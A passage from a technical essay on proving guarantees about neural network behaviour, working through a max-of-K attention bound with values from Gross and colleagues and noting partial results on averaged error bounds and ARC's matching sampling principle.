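Finding the largest of $K$ numbers shows what these conditions might look like. Suppose that each step up in value raises the attention score by at least $g$. Suppose also that attending only to the largest number would give it a lead of at least $m$ over every other answer, and that attending only to another number would put it behind by at most $M$. Ignoring positions and the direct path, the model must be right whenever every smaller number is at least $j$ below the largest, where

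$$m > (K-1)\,M\,e^{-gj}.$$

Typical values in Gross and colleagues' main model are $g = 1.24$, $m = 7$ and $M = 43$. With these values, a gap of 3 is enough for four numbers, a gap of 4 for 20 numbers and a gap of 8 for 1,000. The statement holds for every $K$ and for all weights that meet the three conditions, which can be checked without running the model. But it doesn't cover the 12% of four-number inputs in which another number is one or two below the largest. A real model's worst-case values would also be less favourable than these typical ones.

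A theorem about training would have to show that models reliably end up meeting such conditions. For this task, all 151 models worked in a similar way, which is evidence that they do, but nobody has proved it. Results on other tasks are less uniform. In the work on group operations described earlier, the same proof strategy gave strong guarantees for some networks and none for others.

It is easier to bound the average error over many models than the error of a single model. The theorem of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues covers a family of random networks, but allows large errors on a few of them. If the mean squared error over the family is $\varepsilon^2$, at most 1% of the networks can have a squared error above $100\varepsilon^2$. One version of ARC's matching sampling principle would extend this kind of guarantee to trained networks by averaging over the random choices made in training. ARC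 has made partial progress on this version for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights.
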